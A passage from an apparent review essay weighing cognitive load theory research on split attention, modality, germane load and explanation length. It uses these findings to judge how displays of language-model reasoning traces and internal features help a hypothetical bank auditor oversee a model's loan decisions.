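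Schröppel drew the opposite prediction from the same theory, which is a problem for this defence. Self-contained steps reduce what readers must remember but increase what they must read, and the theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger. Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023) conclude in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* that researchers still lack a comprehensive account of when redundant material helps or hinders learning. Adding a third group that read separate, linked steps without the repetition could have settled the matter. If the defender is right, that group should have reported less load and caught more errors than the group with self-contained steps.

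Shortening an explanation doesn't always improve it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged an AI's reasoning on 15 critical-thinking problems, with explanations of different lengths. When the reasoning was wrong, people did better with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. When it was right, they did well at every length. The experiment was small, but it suggests that extra text does more than add load, since otherwise the shortest explanations should have worked best. A very short explanation may leave out the step that contains the mistake.

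### Summaries that seem more complete

Summaries are a more drastic way to shorten a trace. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared traces from the language model DeepSeek R1 with summaries of under 100 words written by another model. They also tested longer explanations written afterwards and short traces generated by a program from the relevant facts. The 100 participants, 25 for each type, saw five questions about the timing of events in someone's life, along with the answer and the reasoning, and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

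People rated the summaries much higher than the original traces. The rating for "I understood the reasoning followed by the model" was 4.55 for the summaries and 3.46 for the originals. On the NASA-TLX questions, people who read summaries reported significantly less effort and frustration. They also reported less mental demand, 2.87 compared with 4.65, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

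Bhambri and colleagues did not test comprehension. Participants did not have to predict an answer or find a mistake, and the researchers kept only R1 traces that reached the right answer. The ratings therefore measure perceived understanding, and they fit the first premise only in the broad sense that a shorter text feels easier. The summaries also differed from the originals in content, so the drop in effort can't be attributed to presentation alone.

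When asked whether the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps, people rated the original traces 3.33 and the summaries 4.54. A summary of under 100 words has to leave out much of a long trace, but people who read only the summaries couldn't see what was missing. Those who read the originals may have noticed gaps because they had more of the reasoning to examine. These ratings suggest that an auditor who reads only a summary could easily be misled into thinking the model's reasoning was complete.

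### Deleting details and merging them

Saribatur and colleagues did test understanding, and they withheld the explanations during the test. Participants were asked to learn rules for classifying imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new specimens. One group saw full explanations, a second saw explanations with irrelevant details deleted, a third saw explanations that merged related details, such as "water or mud", and a fourth saw explanations with both changes. The groups were uneven, with 19, 15, 19 and 44 people.

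Both groups with merged details classified specimens significantly more accurately than the group with full explanations, though the overall effect only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Deleting details did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did seem to make people faster, since the group with both changes answered more quickly than either the group with merging alone or the group with full explanations.

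Saribatur and colleagues interpret the faster answers as lower cognitive effort. However, they timed the test questions, not the reading of the explanations. At the end, they asked people how much effort memorising had taken, but they do not report the answers. People may have answered sooner because they had learned to check fewer features. That would be useful, but it isn't direct evidence of lower extraneous load.

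Readers of the merged explanations may have done better because they had more information about the rule, rather than because the explanations were easier to process. A full explanation of a flower that grows in water mentions only water, while the merged version mentions "water or mud", so its readers also learn that a flower growing in mud would qualify. Merging alone did not make readers significantly faster, which fits this interpretation.

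Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so people who learned more were not noticeably more confident. Participants were more confident when they were right (80 out of 100) than when they were wrong (69). If confidence was rated as a percentage, its average was close to the average accuracy of about 76%. Simplifying an explanation does not always produce overconfidence, at least when people learn a definite rule and then apply it.

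### Easy to remember, hard to use

An earlier experiment found that an explanation can be easier to take in and worse for making predictions. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), tried to calculate the load of a chart before anyone read it. They worked with charts showing how features such as crime rates affect a model's estimates of house prices. Some features appeared as bars and others as line graphs. The researchers split each curve at its main peaks and dips, so that a curve with one dip counts as two sections. They then timed 305 people reading different charts to find out how much each part should count, which gave

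load ∝ curved sections + 1.83 × straight lines + 0.69 × bars

Five features therefore contribute about 9.2 units when drawn as straight-line graphs and about 3.4 when drawn as bars. This lets a designer estimate how much a change of presentation will save, which is rarely possible. The estimate is rough because the statistical model behind it accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time, even when it included people's age and memory of the chart.

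In the main experiment, 398 people studied one of three charts. The simplest used only bars, the most detailed used only line graphs, and the third, called COGAM, combined a few line graphs with bars. People then drew or described what they remembered. Afterwards, with the chart back in view, they estimated how much a price would change if one feature changed.

People read the bar chart and the mixed chart faster than the line graphs and remembered them better. But their estimation errors were largest with the bar chart and smallest with the line graphs. One participant complained that the bars left too much of the math to the reader. A line graph takes longer to learn, but people can read the answer directly from it. Participants' mental effort ratings did not differ between the charts. The average was 5.77 out of 7, and most people may have found the task too demanding for the scale to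 show a difference.

Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with less load help people form more accurate mental models. This held for what people remembered but not for their estimates, and an auditor who wants to know what happens when an applicant pays off his debts has to make such an estimate. The bar chart also described the housing data less accurately than the other charts, so the charts differed in content as well as presentation. All three charts treated every feature separately, so none could have shown the auditor that income, debts and time in the job interact.

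### When the explanation does the work

The strongest link between low effort and good performance comes from medicine. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 prospective physicians and analysed the answers of 246. Participants judged from chest X-rays whether each patient had COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each of five types. A "why" explanation marked the area of the image relevant to the AI's classification, and a "why-not" explanation explained why the AI had not given a different one. The other three types showed similar images, how the whole model worked, or what change would alter its output.

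| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| What change would alter the output | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why not another classification | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Why this classification | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, but it seems to be calculated across the seven points on the effort scale, not across individual people. At the lowest effort rating, accuracy was lower than the trend would suggest. Herm mentions that people may become careless when a task demands too little of them.

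The table is weaker evidence than it looks that less load leads to better decisions. People reported the most effort when they had the least to read. Without an explanation, they had to diagnose the patient by themselves and did no better than chance. The "why" explanation showed them which part of the lung mattered, so they had less to work out. That would reduce effort and improve accuracy even if nobody understood the AI any better. Herm didn't test whether participants could catch the AI's mistakes, and he warns that the simplest explanations may encourage overreliance.

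Explanations that people like can help them catch an AI's mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI. They overcame 27.5% of its wrong answers when they saw only its prediction. With an explanation written by a language model, they overcame 47.5%, still less than half, and also agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%). They rated these explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust. The explanations gave them more to read, so they can't have helped by reducing the amount of material.

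### Difficulty in real conversations

People in experiments have to finish reading the explanation they are given, but outside the laboratory they can ask for another. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that ChatGPT and Gemini users held between July and October 2025 and agreed to share. They looked for two signs of difficulty: users repeating an earlier request, and users asking for clarification because a response had confused them. They did not measure cognitive load directly.

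Neither length nor poor readability was consistently associated with more difficulty. In financial conversations, longer responses were associated with fewer requests for clarification when their information density was low, and with more when it was high. Among responses rated easy to read by a standard score based on word and sentence length, longer ones were associated with more confusion. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple sentences can still present many ideas that readers have to relate to each other, which is close to what cognitive load theory calls element interactivity.

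Requests for clarification also varied with the user's purpose. When people wanted to learn about finance, the odds of such a request were about 2.6 times as high as in other financial conversations, after adjustment for topic and style. When people only wanted to look something up, the odds were about a quarter lower. These are correlations, and people who want to learn may ask more questions because they care more about understanding the answer.

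Both signs depend on the user noticing a problem, which is their main limitation for oversight. The auditor who misread the loan chart found it easy to read, so she sees no reason to ask about it. In data like these, her conversation would count as one without difficulty.

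## Split attention and the modality effect

Educational psychologists have separated the effects of presentation from those of content more carefully than most researchers who study AI explanations. In well over a hundred comparisons, they have given students the same words and pictures in different arrangements and tested what they learned. If presentation alone affects learning, these comparisons should show it.

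Two effects from cognitive load theory bear on AI explanations, which often combine a chart with text. The split-attention effect is that people learn less when text is separated from the picture it describes than when it is beside the relevant part of the picture. The modality effect is that people learn more from a picture when they hear the accompanying words than when they read them. A designer could apply the first by moving a label and the second by recording a narration, without changing the content.

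### Why the layout might matter

Suppose a biology student is studying a diagram of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, with numbered parts and a key underneath that describes them. To learn what part 7 does, she has to find its entry in the key and read it while remembering what the part looked like, then find the part again and fit the description to it. *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure* (Beege et al., 2019) explains that this searching and remembering takes up working memory she needs for building a schema. She also has to reorient herself each time her eyes move between the diagram and the key. This work is extraneous load because it teaches her nothing about synapses. Putting each description beside its part would remove most of it.

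As with most of the theory's effects, layout should matter more when many elements interact. A student learning only the names of the parts has the capacity to check the key a few times, but one learning how twenty parts work together has little capacity to spare.

Psychologists explain the modality effect in two ways. One account treats it as a form of split attention. Someone reading captions under an animation has to look away from the picture and may miss part of it, while someone listening can keep watching. The other account comes from the cognitive theory of multimedia learning, which the psychologist Richard Mayer developed alongside Sweller's theory and which assumes that people process what they see and what they hear in separate channels, each with its own limit. *How pacing of multimedia instructions can influence modality effects* (Stiller, Freitag and colleagues, 2009) explains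 that written words enter through the eyes and compete with the picture until the reader has converted them into inner speech, while spoken words go directly into the verbal channel and leave the visual one free.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If readers do worse because they have to look away, giving them more time should let them catch up with listeners. If the two channels have separate limits, an extra task that occupies the verbal channel should harm listeners more than readers.

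### How large the effects are

The meta-analyses below pool the results of many experiments and report the benefit of a format in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.8 means that the average student with the better format would outscore about 79% of students with the worse one, and a benefit of 0.2 means she would outscore about 58%.

Beege and colleagues summarise Paul Ginns's 2006 meta-analysis of split attention, which found that placing related text and pictures together had an average benefit of 0.85. The benefit was 0.78 for complex material and a statistically non-significant 0.28 for simple material, a difference that cognitive load theory predicts. The overall figure is higher than both, presumably because some experiments fell into neither group. *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2018) pooled 58 comparisons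 involving 2,426 people and found a smaller average benefit of 0.63.

Estimates of the modality effect have shrunk much more. *Modality and multimedia*, a summary for teachers from Australian Catholic University, reports that Ginns found an average benefit of 0.72 from 43 comparisons in 2005. In 2012, Reinwein reanalysed 86 comparisons and found a benefit of 0.20 after correcting for publication bias, which arises because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. *Visual text or narration?* (Wang, Xie and Li, 2016) pooled 91 studies and found benefits of 0.24 for remembering the material and 0.25 for applying it to new problems.

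Publication bias could plausibly explain much of the decline. Wang, Xie and Li's figures for memory come from 94 comparisons with 8,088 participants, or about 86 people per comparison. An experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 0.20. Most experiments of the usual size would miss an effect that small, and those that did detect it would tend to exaggerate it.

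The strongest support for both effects comes from *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022), a review of 29 earlier reviews covering 1,189 studies and 78,177 participants. Noetel and colleagues found significant benefits for 11 design principles. Presenting related material close together in space or time was among the most beneficial, and they describe the evidence for the modality effect as robust. They also found that good design mattered more for complex material, as the theory predicts, and more in lectures and other settings where students can't control the pace.

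This is strong evidence that layout makes a difference to students. But Noetel and colleagues found that while 11 principles improved learning, only five significantly improved the management of cognitive load. So a layout can help people learn in a way other than the one the theory describes.

### Does a better layout lower the load?

Schroeder and Cenkci later checked this for split attention in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (2020), using 41 comparisons in which researchers had measured load. If a separate key wastes working memory, people who use one should report more load than people who see the labels on the picture. They mostly did not, and the review found no compelling evidence that moving the text closer changed any measure of load.

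This is a serious problem for the first premise, that better presentation lowers extraneous load, because the effect is one of the best supported in the field but its supposed cause does not show up in the measurements. A defender could blame the measurements, since effort ratings did not detect the extra load of the AI coding assistant and may have failed to detect a difference in load here too. Schroeder and Cenkci instead suggest that people do more of the work of connecting words and pictures when the two are together. If so, a good layout helps by getting people to think harder about the right things, and effort ratings need not fall.

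Pouw and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, tested whether distance itself causes the problem. In their first experiment, people combined two pictures while also doing a visual memory task. When the pictures were farther apart, people did worse on the memory task but took no longer to combine them. In the second, people combined a picture with written text. Greater distance made them slower but did not affect their performance on the memory task. Distance therefore hurt performance in both experiments, but only the first showed the sign of higher working memory load that the theory leads us to expect.

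In the third experiment, which used realistic lessons, people looked back and forth between the text and the picture less often when the two were separated. This fits Schroeder and Cenkci's suggestion that a separated layout discourages people from making connections. Increasing the distance did not reduce these eye movements further, and the layout did not affect how much people learned. Pouw and colleagues conclude that separation alone is probably not enough to impair learning.

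Placing text too close to a picture can also hinder learning. Beege and colleagues used a picture of a synapse with 21 labelled processes and varied the length of the lines connecting the labels to the picture. In both of their experiments, with 98 and 85 students, students were best at applying what they had learned when the labels were at a medium distance. In the second experiment, they also remembered most at that distance. Labels that are closer to the picture are also closer to one another, and Beege and colleagues suggest that readers then glance between unrelated labels. They also point out that earlier researchers often did not report their distances, which may explain why only some found a split-attention effect.

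### When readers set the pace

The modality effect depends heavily on who controls the pace. Wang, Xie and Li found larger benefits of speech under certain conditions, again in standard deviations:

| Comparisons included | Remembering | Applying |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| The system sets the pace | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The pictures move | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The lesson is short | 0.38 | 0.33 |

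All three conditions favour someone who would miss something by looking away. A person reading a static page at her own speed can look back and forth between the picture and the text, which only takes extra time.

Stiller and colleagues tested this with 110 university students and an online lesson on the human eye. The lesson had a diagram and 812 words of text, which students either read or heard. The text described twelve parts of the eye in turn, and each part lit up in green on the diagram as it was described. The lesson moved on automatically for some students, while others chose when to get each new piece of text. Listeners did better than readers on the tests when the lesson moved on automatically, but when students set the pace, this advantage disappeared on some tests and reversed on others. Control over the pace reduced mental effort in both formats but improved scores only for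 readers.

Readers can skip what they know and reread a sentence they didn't follow, while listeners have to take the words in order at the speaker's pace. In this lesson the speaker's pace was about 119 words a minute, slower than most adults read. Stiller and colleagues cite earlier work by Huib Tabbers with web lessons of 26 to 70 minutes, in which giving people more time removed the advantage of speech and letting them set the pace often reversed it. They also cite an experiment by Florian Schmidt-Weigand in which people chose when to start each of 16 scenes about how lightning forms, and it made no difference whether they read or listened. A University of Texas thesis, *The effects of presentation pace and modality on learning a multimedia science lesson*, also reports that speech helped overall in a lesson on the heart and circulation, but not when people set their own pace.

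These results fit the explanation that readers learn less because they have to look away. The idea of separate channels has less support. In *Where did the modality principle in multimedia learning go?* (2011), Tabbers and van der Spoel showed 60 people an animation about lightning that Mayer had used in some of the original research. Half the participants also had to count, which occupies the part of working memory that handles speech. If the channels were separate, counting should have harmed listeners more than readers, but it harmed both equally. Listeners also learned no more than readers did. In a second experiment with 70 people, the researchers sped the animation up or slowed it down, expecting speech to help most at high speed, but found no differences.

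These failures are good evidence against Ginns's original estimate of 0.72, but only weak evidence against the 0.43 that Wang, Xie and Li found for lessons in which the learner doesn't control the pace. If each experiment had equal numbers of readers and listeners, both would fail to detect a true benefit of 0.72 only about one time in thirty, but both would fail to detect a benefit of 0.43 more than a third of the time.

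The evidence that speech harms people who control the pace is also weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help them. Individual experiments have found harm, but Wang, Xie and Li did not when they pooled the results. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* describes a new meta-analysis of Mayer's studies from 1990 to 2022, which also found that spoken words reliably help when students can't control the pace.

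### What this predicts for an overseer

Suppose the bank now uses a language model to assess applications, and the auditor has a display of the model's internal features for one refusal. A graph in the middle of the screen shows numbered features, joined by lines where one influences another. A table on the right gives each feature a name, such as "unstable employment". A third panel contains the applicant's file, the model's written reasons, and the words that activated each feature.

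To understand one line in the graph, say from feature 212 to feature 880, she looks up both names in the table and then finds the passage that activated each feature. She has to remember two numbers, two names, two passages and the line, or seven elements by a rough count like the one used for the loan rules. If the names were on the graph, she wouldn't need to remember the numbers, and the count would drop to five.

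The split-attention research therefore favours putting the names on the graph. This should help mainly when she has to work out how several features combine, since a question about a single feature involves few elements in either layout. But if sixty features are close together, their names will be too, and Beege and colleagues' results suggest that she would waste effort on unrelated neighbours. The graph could instead show only the names around the feature she has selected.

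The auditor needs feature 212's name to make sense of it, but she can read the model's written reasons without the graph, so copying them into the graph might produce the redundancy effect. It would probably be better to leave the text where it is and highlight the relevant passage when she selects a feature, so that she doesn't have to search for it or see the same text twice.

The modality effect gives designers little reason to add speech, because the auditor sets her own pace, the graph doesn't move, and she may need to check a sentence several times or quote it in a report. If designers want speech anyway, they should keep the written version on the screen. Noetel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 comparisons that found a small benefit (an effect size of 0.15) from presenting words in both forms, although cognitive load theorists had expected people to learn less that way. The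 benefit came from adding text to speech, and adding speech to text did not help.

An overseer who watches an AI agent carry out a task, and has to stop it if something goes wrong, can't set the pace, so she is more like a student watching an animation. Spoken commentary might help her keep her eyes on what the agent is doing. The auditor with forty files and a deadline is in between, because she could compensate for a bad layout by taking longer but may not feel she has time.

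For most overseers, the benefits should be smaller than the classroom averages, because layout matters less when people control the pace. Labels that help a newcomer can also distract an expert, and pictures can raise students' certainty more than their accuracy.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups of auditors the same graph, with the feature names on the graph for one group and in a separate table for the other. Both groups would then predict the model's decision on new applications, say how confident they were and do a second task to measure cognitive load.

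### Three tools for reading a language model

Three studies evaluated displays meant to make a language model easier to follow, though none ran that test. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents ReTrace, which turns a reasoning trace into an interactive diagram. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains a model's internal workings to non-specialists. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which helps users find errors in a trace. All three studies collected users' opinions, but they differ in what else they measured.

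| | ReTrace | ELIA | ReasonDiag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Comprehension | Tested | Tested | Tasks set, no scores reported |
| Cognitive load | NASA-TLX | Not measured | Not measured |
| Compared with a simpler display | Yes, the plain trace | No | No |

The ReTrace study is the most informative. ReTrace uses a second language model to divide each reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarize each phase. Users see the summaries first and can click through to the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another places them along a timeline. Each participant used both versions and the plain trace, with a different problem each time and no time limit.

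People found the diagrams easier. The median load on the NASA-TLX was 20.5 with the plain trace, 12.5 with the blocks and 15 with the timeline, though only the blocks differed significantly from the plain trace. Felder and colleagues report a significant difference on only one of the six scales, performance, which measures how successful people thought they were. Part of the lower load score therefore reflects higher perceived success.

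The results show less evidence of actual success. Felder and colleagues report only one significant gain in comprehension, and it was on a question whose answer the diagrams displayed. People had to estimate what percentage of the trace the model had spent checking its work, and the typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points with the plain trace to 0.3 with the blocks. Participants' summaries of the model's strategy also tended to be better, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1. When they had to find the step at which the model became confident of its answer, 13 of the 18 succeeded with the blocks, 11 with the plain trace and only 8 with the timeline, although people had rated the timeline easiest to use.

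An overseer most needs to know whether the model's answer is right. Seventeen of the 18 judged this correctly with the plain trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal an improvement, because people could solve them without the trace. One problem was to find how many years passed between a truce that expired in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. The study shows that a better display can make a trace feel easier to read and certain facts about it easier to find, but not whether it would help anyone catch more errors.

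ELIA is closer to the auditor's display. One of its pages shows a graph of a model's internal features, each with a label, and a second AI model explains the graph in writing. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the explanation describes features for country-related terms that become active as the model computes its answer. In automatic checks, between 87% and 100% of the statements in these explanations matched the underlying analysis, depending on the type of explanation.

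Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Novices got 95% right, people with intermediate experience 98% and experts 100%. The researchers take the small gap as a sign that ELIA reduced the barriers for novices. To support that conclusion, they would need a comparison group who answered the same questions without the AI's explanations, since the questions may have been easy. The correlation between experience and scores was 0.30, which was not significant, but with 18 people it would have had to be nearly 0.5 to be significant. Participants also relied on the person running the session for context, which the auditor would not have.

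Their comments are consistent with the research on layout but don't test it. Many felt overwhelmed by the main graph because it showed so much at once. They preferred a page that let them explore a small part of the network, and they asked for explanations that appear where the user is pointing.

ReasonDiag checks each step of a reasoning trace for factual and logical errors, marks suspicious steps in red and draws lines from each step to those that depend on it. Selecting a step scrolls the original text to the matching passage. Sixteen people used it on two faulty traces to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the errors and explain them. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. The paper doesn't report how often they were right, and nobody attempted the same tasks with the text alone, so the ratings can't support the paper's claim that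 the tool works better than plain text.

The missing scores matter because many of the steps ReasonDiag marked in red were not errors. On 13 hand-checked traces, it flagged about 80% of the real errors, but only about 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten errors would have roughly eight correct flags and eighteen false alarms. A user who clicks on a red step and accepts it as an error might well say the tool made errors easy to locate, even if that step was correct.

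Users also complained about the lines between nodes. One said that with many connections on the screen, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". ReasonDiag draws these connections to spare users from searching the text for them, but users may still have to search the diagram when the trace is long.

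## Germane load and whether the theory can fail a test

Suppose a designer makes the auditor's display less demanding by moving the labels and cutting the repetition. The second premise is that the auditor will use the freed working memory to build a schema of how the bank's model works. Theorists call this use of working memory germane load, and their two definitions of it rule out different results.

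### How the definition changed

Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (1998) introduced the term "germane load". Until then, research on the theory had dealt almost entirely with reducing extraneous load. They pointed out that an undemanding lesson can still teach little. Students often skip worked examples until they get stuck on a problem. Adding questions to an example, or leaving out a step for students to fill in, makes it harder but gets them to think about it. Germane load is the load from this extra thinking. Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third load, added to intrinsic and extraneous load, and advised designers to increase it as long as the total fits within working memory.

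In 2010, Sweller redefined germane load as the working memory that a person devotes to intrinsic load. EdTech Books' *Cognitive Load Theory* quotes him as writing that germane load "does not constitute an independent source of cognitive load". In 2019, Sweller and colleagues gave the reason for the change. If germane load simply replaced the extraneous load that a designer removed, total load would stay the same, but numerous studies had found that it fell.

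To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the auditor has 10 units of working memory. Understanding the bank's scoring rule takes 5, and coping with a badly arranged display takes 4. After a redesign, the display takes only 1.

| | Total load before | Total load after |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 definition (intrinsic + extraneous + germane) | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 |
| Current definition (intrinsic + extraneous) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

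Under the 1998 definition, she works as hard as before but uses the three freed units for learning, whereas under the current definition her load has to fall by three units.

The 1998 definition could be consistent with the studies that found a fall. If the auditor put only one of the freed units into learning, her total would drop to 8 and she would still learn more than before. Only a fall of the full 3 units, combined with better learning, would contradict the definition. Effort ratings can't detect this because they have no fixed units, so the definition ruled out very little.

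The current definition rules out more results than the 1998 one did. Suppose the display asks the auditor to explain each deduction in her own words, which adds 2 units of load, and she learns more. In 1998 a theorist could have called those 2 units germane, but now they must be either intrinsic or extraneous. If the questions did not change what she was supposed to learn, the added load is extraneous. Extraneous load should not help anyone learn, so her improvement would count against the theory.

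### A label for every result

*Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (de Jong, 2009) reviewed the 35 most cited articles on cognitive load in education, along with some newer ones, and concluded that the theory is "hard or even impossible to falsify". When students report a high load, a researcher can call it germane if they do well on a test and extraneous if they do badly.

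Researchers have explained equal ratings in the same way. One team found that two versions of a lesson led to different test scores but similar effort ratings. The team suggested that one version might have caused high extraneous and low germane load, and the other the reverse, so the differences cancelled out.

De Jong also gives an example of an explanation that did not hold up in a later test. In 1998, Sweller and his co-authors described students who reported more load when they practised on problems with varied stories than when the stories were similar. The students with varied stories also did better on new problems, so Sweller and his co-authors reasoned that the extra load had to be germane. In the later study, people learned to find faults in a distillery, and varied practice again helped them with new problems, but they did not report more load.

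Many researchers have not measured load. They infer from low test scores that the load was too high, then use the load to explain the scores. Sweller and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that many early experiments did not try to compare load directly, and that researchers took better learning as support for the theory.

Measuring load would not solve the whole problem, because the theory is about overload, and effort ratings do not show where overload begins. De Jong compares two experiments that used seven-point scales. The group with the best results in one experiment rated its load at about 3, while the group with the worst results in the other rated its load at about 2.5.

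The theory could also have explained the opposite of Schröppel's result with self-contained reasoning steps. If his readers had caught more errors, he could have called the load from the repeated context germane. Since they did not, it looks extraneous.

### Dropping the third load

Kalyuga (2011), in *Cognitive Load Theory*, accepts much of this criticism. He works at Sweller's university and wants to save the theory by making it smaller. He warns that explanations based on germane load can become circular, saying that students learned more because germane load rose and that the load must have been germane because they learned more. He found no experiment designed to test germane load whose result the concept had predicted. Intrinsic load has a better record. Researchers added it to explain why reducing extraneous load had no effect when the material was simple.

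Kalyuga therefore keeps only intrinsic and extraneous load, and uses "germane" for the working memory that people actually devote to intrinsic load. He also proposes isolating extraneous load by giving similar people two versions of a lesson with exactly the same learning goal, and attributing any difference in load or performance to the presentation.

This is an improvement, but it leaves researchers some freedom in deciding what the learning goal was. Kalyuga himself says that prompts to explain each step of a solution raise intrinsic load, because students now connect the steps to general principles. If such prompts help, a researcher can say that they enlarged the goal, and if they don't, that the goal stayed the same and the prompts were a distraction.

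Counting interacting elements before the experiment leaves researchers less freedom to choose a label for the load that fits the results. The theory then predicts that a better presentation will help with material above a certain count and make little difference below it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are only estimates, but because they are made in advance, they can turn out to be wrong.

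The theory's advice to teachers has also been specific enough to fail. According to the theory, students should start with worked examples, move on to partly completed problems and only then solve problems alone. It also implies that practising recall doesn't help with complex material. Leppink (2020) argues in *Revisiting cognitive load theory* that there is clear evidence against this advice. The evidence includes studies of "productive failure", in which students attempt problems before anyone shows them how, and studies in which students practise recalling what they have read. If Leppink is right, the advice has failed a test, so de Jong's charge is too broad. The charge applies to germane load and to any study that identifies the type of load from the test scores, but not to predictions about layout or practice that researchers make beforehand.

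### Text that is hard to read

One advance prediction of cognitive load theory is that blurred or awkward fonts should make learning harder, because text that is hard to read adds extraneous load. Some psychologists have argued that such fonts help, because readers who struggle with a text slow down and think about it more carefully. An influential 2011 study found that students learned more from hard-to-read fonts. However, a 2018 meta-analysis found almost no average effect, with a difference of −0.01 standard deviations for remembering what people had read and 0.03 for applying it. Other researchers have criticised the meta-analysis's methods.

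*Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect* (Beege, January 2026) reports two experiments that may explain the mixed results. The first used a biology text about communities of species, shown either in clear type or in a blurred version that the researchers made by repeatedly printing and scanning the page until it was hard to read but still legible. They also wrote the text in two styles with the same content, one in short sentences averaging 1.48 elements each and one in long sentences averaging 3.68. They predicted in advance that the blurred type would help readers of the short sentences but not readers of the long ones. The second experiment used concept maps, which are diagrams of linked ideas.

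Blurring had no general effect on learning, but it helped when element interactivity was low. The two experiments had only 76 and 74 students, or about 19 in each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, Beege and his colleagues stated their prediction and counted the elements before they saw the results, as defenders of the theory recommend.

It is less clear that cognitive load theory predicts this result. If readers of short sentences have working memory to spare, the theory predicts that blurred type will do them little harm, but not that they will learn more. Predicting the benefit requires a further assumption, that difficulty makes people try harder. The result is awkward for the two-load version because students given the blurred type had the same text and goal as the others, but reported more extraneous load and learned more. A defender can reply that the blurred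 type made them devote more working memory to the content, but Kalyuga places learners' engagement outside the theory.

The sentence counts are also open to dispute. De Jong discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers made sentences more complex without changing the content, and treated the added load as intrinsic. He thought it was mostly extraneous. By his reasoning, the long sentences in the biology text were also bad presentation, so students who got them in blurred type had two presentation problems at once.

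These results don't justify blurring the auditor's display. Her scoring rule has three conditions, and the experiments found no benefit for that kind of material. A blurred display might make her more cautious without making her better calibrated. The 2018 meta-analysis found that hard-to-read text lowered people's predictions of how much they had learned by 0.43 standard deviations, but when people learn the same amount, feeling less sure improves their calibration only if they were overconfident to begin with. Beege and his colleagues measured how closely students' judgments matched their scores and found that hard-to-read type did not improve the match.

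### Asking people which load they felt

If people could report the three loads separately, researchers would not have to guess which one had changed. One research team tried to measure intrinsic load by asking students how difficult the content was, extraneous load by asking how difficult it was to learn with the material, and germane load by asking how much they had concentrated. Kalyuga reports that the ratings rose and fell together, which suggests that they partly measured the same thing.

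Researchers disagree about what the same question measures. According to Kalyuga, one study used ratings of learning difficulty as a measure of germane load, and another used them as a measure of extraneous load. De Jong found the results of separate questionnaires so inconsistent that he doubted whether students could distinguish the types of load.

The questionnaire in the blurred-text experiments is newer and somewhat better. It has two questions about intrinsic load, three about extraneous load and two about germane load. In the first experiment, the consistency of the answers within each group was 0.80 for intrinsic load, 0.80 for extraneous load and 0.60 for germane load, where 1 is perfect. Blurred type raised the ratings of extraneous load, as it should have, so people can apparently recognise extraneous load when its source is that obvious.

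Germane load is harder to ask about. One of the two items is "My point while dealing with the task was to understand everything correctly". The auditor who believes that the applicant would score 59 after clearing his debts could honestly agree with that. The item measures what she was trying to do, and she may have tried hard and still built the wrong schema. *Which Is in Play in Working Memory during Complex Learning* (Zheng, 2023), a conference poster, reports an experiment that found no relationship between germane load and performance. A questionnaire like this can't establish that readers turned their spare capacity into understanding.

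### Whether readers use the capacity they gain

If Kalyuga's version of cognitive load theory is right, the second premise is not a prediction of the theory. Reducing extraneous load frees working memory, but the theory doesn't determine how much of it a particular person will use, or for what. Kalyuga says that this depends on motivation and engagement, and that designers need methods from outside the theory to influence them.

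The premise may be especially doubtful at work. Wolfgang Schnotz and Christian Kürschner propose defining intrinsic load as the demand of performing a task and germane load as the additional demand of learning from it. Kalyuga objects that the two can't be separated because almost every task a student does is a learning task. That is reasonable in a classroom, but the bank pays its auditor to decide files, and she can do that without learning the rule, just as Sweller's students solved their number puzzles without learning theirs.

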